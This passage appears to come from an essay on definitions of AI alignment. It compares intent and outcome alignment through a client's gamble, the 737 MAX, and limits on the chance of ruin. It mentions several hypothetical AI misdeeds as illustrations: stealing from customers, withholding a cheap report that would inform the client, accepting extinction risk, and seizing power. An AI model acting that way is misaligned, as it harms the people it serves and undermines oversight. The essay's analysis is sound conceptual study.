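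This reading fits Hubinger's definition poorly, because the definition is about actions, and a good average can include a terrible action. For example, an AI that stole from one customer in a thousand might still have an excellent overall record.

### When the average misleads

The record also depends on whether losses carry over. Suppose Ana doesn't get a fresh $100,000 each time, and her AI stakes everything she has on the same odds ten times in a row. Each success multiplies her money by 2.5, and each failure divides it by five. Her expected wealth after ten rounds is about $9.7 million, but the median is about $39,000, and she has a 62% chance of ending with less than she started with. After 100 rounds, the median is about $8.

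An AI that maximised expected dollars would keep going because every round raises the average, but almost all of that average comes from a few extremely lucky runs that Ana will probably never see.

This doesn't refute Hubinger's claim either. Most people would object to the policy before the first round, so the AI isn't intent aligned in his sense. Its goal was wrong for Ana, and pursuing it competently made things worse. Judging a choice by what people knew at the time doesn't mean approving whichever option has the highest average outcome.

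### Who should have known what?

The reviewer raised a harder case, in which a well-meaning AI researcher unwittingly builds a powerful AI with bad goals. The result may be a catastrophe, and the reviewer asked in what sense the researcher lacks capability robustness.

 The answer depends on what the researcher could have found out.

If a well-meaning researcher skipped a standard safety test that would have revealed the problem, the failure was one of competence and doesn't refute the claim. If no test would have revealed it, the researcher may have been as careful as anyone could be. But people who build such systems usually know that some might be dangerous, so others can judge the decision to go ahead by that risk and may call it reckless, even if every later step was careful.

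Some people use the Boeing 737 MAX to make a similar point about machines. Its MCAS software lowered the plane's nose when sensor readings indicated that the nose was too high. On two flights the sensors failed and the software pushed the nose down unnecessarily, killing everyone aboard, more than 300 people in all. The software was arguably aligned, since it did what its designers intended with the data it had, though one can reply that they would have wanted it to ignore bad data.

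Judging by what people knew at the time doesn't excuse everyone involved. The software's command made sense given the sensor reading, but not all pilots had learned that the software existed or how to stop it. Letting them fly without that training was already a bad decision before either plane took off.

An AI shouldn't be able to pass the test by staying ignorant, so we have to count what it should have found out as well as what it knew. Suppose a $2,000 report would have shown for certain whether Ana's plan would fail. Her expected wealth would be $188,000 with the report and $158,000 without it. An AI that knew about the report and didn't mention it would have served her badly, even if its 60% estimate was right and the plan succeeded.

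### Intent alignment and outcome alignment

Some researchers use "outcome alignment" to mean that an AI's effects, not just its intentions, match what is good. One online discussion separates four possibilities: the AI intends to do what a person wants it to do, it does so, it intends to pursue the person's true goals, or it achieves them. Ana wanted her AI to run the plan, and it did. It was also trying to make her richer, which was her reason for choosing the plan. Her case meets the first three conditions but not the fourth, because the AI didn't make her richer.

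A definition of alignment can shift from pursuing a goal to accomplishing it without comment. Korinek and Balwit's *Aligned with Whom?* introduces alignment as getting AI systems to pursue the goals we want them to pursue, then describes the "direct" alignment problem as whether a system accomplishes its operator's goals. The difference matters for Ana's AI, which pursued her goal but didn't accomplish it.

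Defenders of outcome alignment argue that people ultimately want good outcomes, and that a neat technical definition is at best a loose proxy for those outcomes. A researcher who thinks only about intentions might overlook other ways an AI could cause a disaster, which is a good reason to consider outcomes when choosing what to work on.

A failed gamble is a weaker reason to make the outcome part of what "aligned" means. Christiano objects that if an AI is aligned whenever running it leads to good long-term results, alignment research has to cover almost everything that could prevent a catastrophe, including the physics needed to avoid a disastrous high-energy experiment. Defining alignment by outcomes also conflates making an AI better intentioned with making it more capable, since either can improve results.

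Another difficulty is that Ana's AI would be outcome aligned if her plan succeeded and not if it failed, even though the AI would be the same in both cases. Defining an aligned AI as one that its user won't regret deploying has the same problem, because Ana may regret using hers while Marta is delighted with an identical one. A company checking whether its AI is outcome aligned before selling it can only estimate how likely various results are, which is an ex ante judgment.

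### When there is no next time

The best argument for an outcome test concerns irreversible losses. If Ana loses $80,000, she can earn some of it back, and other customers may do well from the same policy, but no later success can make up for an AI causing human extinction. People who worry about extinction want to know that it won't happen, and hearing that the AI will make reasonable decisions gives them little comfort.

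Christiano's definition gives even less to people seeking assurance, who need more than good intent. He has said that an AI doesn't fail at alignment in his sense if it accepts a risk of extinction that its user would, on reflection, find unacceptable, because it may still be trying to do what the user wants. Hubinger's impact alignment requires more, since people can judge such a gamble bad before they know the result.

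They can also set a limit on the probability of ruin, meaning an unrecoverable loss. Such a limit is itself an ex ante test. If the limit is 1%, an AI that takes a 10% chance of extinction fails even if everyone survives, and one that stays within the limit passes even if the disaster happens. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* mentions a definition of this kind, which requires an AI to perform a certain very advanced task with less than a 50% chance of killing everyone, but sets it aside as too minimal for its purposes. Few people would find a 50% limit reassuring, but it can be lowered without waiting for the outcome.

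A limit on each action isn't enough, though. If an AI takes 1,000 independent actions, each with a 0.1% chance of ruin, the chance that at least one causes it is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Each action might look acceptable by itself, but to keep the total risk below 1%, the chance for each action would have to be about 1 in 100,000. People are therefore right to distrust a series of individually reasonable gambles, but they need a limit on the risk of the whole series.

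A fixed limit on the chance of ruin also differs from maximising expected value, which can accept a higher chance of ruin in exchange for a large enough gain. The limit rules that out, so it may forbid gambles worth taking. A limit of zero would forbid nearly everything, often including doing nothing, since a dangerous disease or a hostile rival may be more likely to cause ruin if the AI doesn't act. Christiano therefore argues that anyone who talks about safe AI must mean a milder standard than never making a serious mistake, one that weighs the risk of catastrophe against the downsides of inaction.

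Defenders of an outcome test can still say that a limit is only as reliable as the estimate behind it, and the AI may supply that estimate. Suppose an AI reports a one-in-a-million chance of ruin, but there is a 1% chance that its model is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10,000, or 100 times what the AI reported. A sensible limit has to apply to this larger figure.

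This is a serious practical problem, but an outcome test doesn't solve it. The most direct way to find out whether an AI would seize power is to give it a real opportunity, and nobody can do that safely. Anyone deciding whether to deploy such a system has to rely on tests in which failure would be survivable, and on reasons to think the AI would behave the same way when failure would not be survivable.
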